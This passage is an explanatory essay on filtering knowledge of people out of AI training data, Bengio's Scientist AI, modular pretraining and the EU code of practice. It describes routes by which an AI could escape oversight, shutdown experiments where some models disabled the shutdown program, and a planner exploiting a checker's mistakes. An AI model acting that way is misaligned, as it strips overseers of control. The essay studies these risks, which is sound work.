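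Corrections are usually incomplete too. If residents complain and the manager tells the planner to stop sending empty buses down Mill Lane at night, a planner that knows little about people may send them down the next street, past just as many bedrooms. In toxicity experiments by Li, Chen and colleagues, a small model trained on some abusive text was easier to steer away from abuse than one trained on very little, which also suggests that knowledge can make correction easier. But a system that understands its engineers would be better at behaving well only while they watch.

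### Stopping a system

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives three examples of how a system might escape human oversight: copying its parameters to an outside server, setting up unmonitored communication channels, or persuading its operators to turn off the monitoring. Only the last clearly depends on understanding people, so a system trained only on computer manuals might still manage the other two.

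Experiments on shutdown also suggest that knowledge of computers can be enough for a model to resist control. Schlatter and colleagues had language models work through simple mathematics problems on a computer that was due to shut down before they finished. Some models disabled the shutdown program, in some cases even when instructed not to interfere. These models had been trained on plenty of text about people, but disabling the program only required them to edit a file.

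Knowledge of people can even give a system a reason to let them stop it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered a machine that wants what a person wants but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide. If u is the action's unknown value to the person, acting is worth E[u] on average and switching off is worth 0. If the person never makes mistakes, letting the person decide is worth E[max(u, 0)], which is never lower than either of the other two values.

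Suppose a new timetable has a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2, and waiting is worth 6, because the person blocks the bad timetable. If the person judges wrongly a fraction e of the time, waiting is worth

6(1 − e) − 4e = 6 − 10e,

which beats acting at once only when e is below 0.4. The machine therefore waits because it is unsure what the person wants and also expects the person's decision to be informative. Withholding human-society data would leave it unsure, but might also leave it unable to tell whether a stop order reflects a judgment about the timetable or a fault in the wiring. Knowledge of people can also weaken the machine's reason to wait, if it learns that this person is wrong half the time. And the argument doesn't apply to a machine that wants something else.

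### Two costs in capability

Filtering can make a system worse at the withheld subject, as intended, but also at other work that draws on that subject. For example, a developer might remove psychology from the training data so that a planning system can't manipulate its inspectors. The system might then fail to predict that people leaving a burning station will head for the entrance they came in by.

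The filters for biology and medicine caused little collateral damage on average, but an average can hide a large loss on one task. Suppose a developer tests a model on 50 tasks and it scores 80% on each. After filtering, it still scores 80% on 49 of them, but its score for predicting which stop closures residents will accept falls to 30%. The average falls only from 80% to 79%, which could be mistaken for noise. If that task makes up 30% of the planner's real work, its overall success rate falls from 80% to 65%.

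Developers can reduce this risk by reporting the results for each task separately. That only helps with tasks someone has thought to test, and general exams contain few questions about bus stops. Removing knowledge of human society is also likely to damage a planner's other abilities more than removing knowledge of virology, because much more of its work depends on understanding society.

### Keeping the text but recording who wrote it

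The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to develop a design called Scientist AI. Its developers want the system to understand people without taking on their goals or trying to please them.

The first step is to sort the training text into two kinds of record. Measurements, proven theorems and the results of running code go in as facts, and nearly everything else goes in as a communication act, a record of who said something, where and when. For example, Bengio and colleagues would record that the Flat Earth Society's website stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. That record is true even though the claim is false. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains that contested claims enter the data only as communication acts.

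Next, developers train a model, the Predictor, to estimate the probability that a statement is true, given all these records. For each claim it must consider "the claim is true" as one possible explanation of why someone made it. Suppose a residents' group writes that night buses wake their children. Before reading this, the Predictor gives the claim a probability of 0.5. It expects the group to complain with probability 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false. Bayes' rule then gives

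(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.75.

If the group also wants the route moved to raise the value of its members' houses, it might complain with probability 0.5 even when the buses are quiet, and the answer falls to about 0.55. The Predictor can make that adjustment only if it has some information about homeowners, so the design depends on a good model of humans.

The Predictor learns only from a fixed set of records, so its training also never rewards it for what happens after someone uses its answer. It therefore gets no credit for steering events towards its forecasts. LawZero illustrates the danger of such steering with a footballer who predicts that his team will lose and then plays badly to make the prediction come true.

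Before releasing an answer, ordinary software uses the Predictor to estimate how likely a specified harm is if the answer is released and if it is withheld. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps will produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor gives the steps a 55% chance of working, but it also estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure will lead to harm, so the software withholds it. The formal version compares log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), instead of probabilities. On that scale, a rise in the chance of harm from 0.1% to 0.2% equals a rise from 33% to 50%, which makes the rule sensitive to small risks of something terrible.

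### How good is the case for Scientist AI?

The evidence so far is mathematical. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it would raise the risk of the specified harm beyond a set limit even with the software check in place. They prove that

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

They group untrained Predictors by the size of their errors, and R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that a trained Predictor is dangerous would be at most one in a million. But they concede that nobody can compute either number in practice.

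They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a Predictor checks a mental-health chatbot, and harming 100 users takes 100 wrong safety judgments per user, or 10,000 in total. If 1% of Predictors made any given mistake and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. This is only an illustration, and their proof doesn't assume independence. If the mistakes instead shared a single cause, such as a habit of underrating slow psychological harm, the share could be close to 1%.

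The design also has practical gaps. The paper specifies what sorting the text must achieve but gives no finished procedure for doing it. It does not address deliberate misuse or harm from honest mistakes, and it assumes that withholding an answer is the safe choice, which suits a question about toxins better than a request for an evacuation route.

After Bengio's talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, one listener worried that attackers could plant false statements in the data. Bengio replied that a planted page would be entered only as a record that someone published it. This helps, but the Predictor would still have to recognise that 190 websites repeating a claim may have a single owner. When asked what would be hardest, he said that the meaning of the Predictor's statements might drift from what people mean by them, and he suggested comparing its usage with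 that of an ordinary language model.

Another listener pointed out that an agent working under the Predictor's supervision would still need to know something about human values. Bengio agreed that the Predictor is only one part of a safe agent and said that people should decide, ideally by democratic means, which harms it must prevent. An ignorant planner paired with a knowledgeable checker may need many attempts to find an acceptable plan. The checker could veto the field beside the cemetery, but a veto gives the planner at most one bit of information about what the manager wants. If the checker has an independent 1% chance of missing each bad plan, and the planner submits 300 different bad plans, the chance that at least one gets through is 95%. Bengio acknowledged that developers would have to design agents that don't exploit the checker's mistakes.

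### Putting knowledge in a removable part

A developer can also let a model learn a sensitive subject but keep most of that knowledge in a part of the network that can be switched off. Cloud and colleagues proposed a method for this, gradient routing, in 2024. It blocks some of the changes that training would make to the model's parameters, depending on the subject of the text. Text about viruses, for example, mainly changes parameters set aside for viruses.

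In 2025, Shilov and colleagues developed a variant called selective gradient masking, in which text labelled with the unwanted subject changes only the parameters reserved for that subject. They used it to remove biology knowledge from a model trained on English Wikipedia. Restoring that knowledge took seven times as many fine-tuning steps as after a standard unlearning method.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects. They gave each layer of an 800-million-parameter model a large core block and four small modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Text on these subjects totalled 1% of the amount of general text. When the model trained on general text, training updated the core, and a fifth of the time a random module was also switched on so that the core would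 work with or without one. When the model trained on virology, training always updated the virology module but updated the core only half the time. After training, a developer can switch off any module.

The researchers scored each model on a subject by how far through training a standard model reaches the same loss. A score of 1 means the model matches the finished standard model, and 0.6 means it matches the standard model 60% of the way through training. In a test on children's stories sorted by topic, the modular model scored 0.99 on a topic whose module was on and 0.61 on a topic whose module was off. Separate models trained on filtered text scored 0.99 and 0.65. The modular model's scores were also close to those of filtered models on the four real subjects.

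A score of 0.61 is far from ignorance. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models get much of their score on any subject from general knowledge of language, which no module can remove. The gap between removed and retained subjects widened with size in models from 50 million to five billion parameters, though the researchers trained the largest only once. Their attempt to restore the removed knowledge used about half a million tokens, while the longest attack on the biology filter used 305 million, so it was a much easier test.

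The method may be most useful when some of the training text is unlabelled. When the researchers labelled only half of the text, the modular model scored 0.60 on the removed subjects, while models trained on filtered text scored 0.85 because the filter let the unlabelled half through. This is probably because once a module specialises in a subject, it also absorbs what the model learns from similar unlabelled text, though the researchers haven't tested this explanation directly. If it holds for human-society data, a developer wouldn't need to find every sentence about jealousy or debt.

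However, a module for human society would have to be much larger than one for virology. In another test on children's stories, Roland and colleagues set aside 20% of the text for modules, and the score on the remaining topics was about 0.88. It was 0.94 in the first test, which set aside only four of 48 topics. They also warn that a clean separation may be impossible when an unwanted ability overlaps heavily with a wanted one. A transit planner's knowledge of what passengers tolerate overlaps heavily with its knowledge of what inspectors tolerate. Roland and colleagues do not know whether post-training would preserve the separation, and they measured only how well the models predict text, not how well the models do a job.

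### Different versions for different users

Removable modules would let a company give different users different knowledge. A vaccine laboratory could get a version with virology, while the public gets one without it. Filtering requires a separate training run for each version, so five versions cost five times as much as one. A single run with four modules can produce 16 versions, because each module can be on or off. Roland and colleagues found that switching on several modules together didn't make the model worse at the subjects it kept. They also tried training a core model on filtered text and then fitting a small add-on for each subject. This worked about as well with one add-on but generally got worse with several.

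A transit agency could answer passengers' letters with the full version and design tracks with a version that lacks the module on people. This would limit what a faulty track planner could do to its inspectors, without making the replies to passengers worse.

The arrangement depends on who gets which version and what they do with it. A criminal can steal a laboratory's password, and an authorised user can pass on an answer. Knowledge can also pass between versions in ordinary office work. If the track planner reads the full version's summary of passengers' letters, it learns some of what its missing module would have supplied. The developer of an open-weight model can delete a module before release but can't recall the model afterwards, and anyone can try to train the missing knowledge back in.

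### Giving the planner measurements

The last design gives a planner measured quantities, such as the figure for how riders respond to fares, instead of the text they came from. Suppose an agency has 4,000 complaint letters. Staff or a separate language model would choose categories such as noise, crowding and missed connections, then count the complaints in each category at each stop. The planner would receive a table of these counts, with their dates and uncertainty, and could work out where to add a bus without reading the letters.

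People already use most planning software this way, but researchers haven't compared a capable AI planner that receives such tables with one that reads the letters. The main objection is Goodhart's law, which applies to these counts as much as to an inspection. If one stop produces 120 complaints a month, the planner can eliminate them by closing the stop. The agency can add a second number, such as passengers carried, and forbid closures without approval. Each fix requires someone who knows why people complain, and that person may notice the problem only after the stop has closed.

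Tables also reveal more about people than their makers intend. Ticket records show when people go to work and where they worship, and a planner might learn from repair logs that inspectors visit less often in December. The agency can round the figures and leave out names and times, though this reduces accuracy. It also has to trust whoever makes the table. If a language model makes it from the letters, that model has all the knowledge of people that the agency kept from the planner, and a mistake or bias in its categories will affect every plan.

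### Filtering in the EU's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. A code of practice published in July 2025 suggests ways to do this. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) describes the code as voluntary and lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among its signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

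*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) commits developers to safeguards that hold up against attacks such as fine-tuning. It gives eight examples, the first of which is filtering the training data. Others include monitoring a model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse certain requests, and initially limiting access to users the company has vetted. Developers can choose among them, so the code doesn't require filtering, let alone require a model to be ignorant of human society. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that developers typically use several layers of protection.

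The code's one example of data to filter is text that might give a model bad tendencies, such as written reasoning that doesn't reflect how a model reached its answer. This example concerns a model's propensities, whereas the best evidence for filtering concerns its knowledge. There may be good reasons for choosing this example, but a developer who follows it shouldn't expect results like those of the biology filter.

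Signing the code doesn't prove that a company obeys the law, according to the wording reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. The Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) states that companies can also show compliance in other ways and that the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026.

The reporting provision may be the most useful one for filtering. It requires a signatory to describe each safeguard and its limitations to the EU's AI Office before a model goes on sale. A company that relied on filtering out the inspectors' handbook would therefore have to disclose that the model could still use the handbook if someone pasted it into a prompt.
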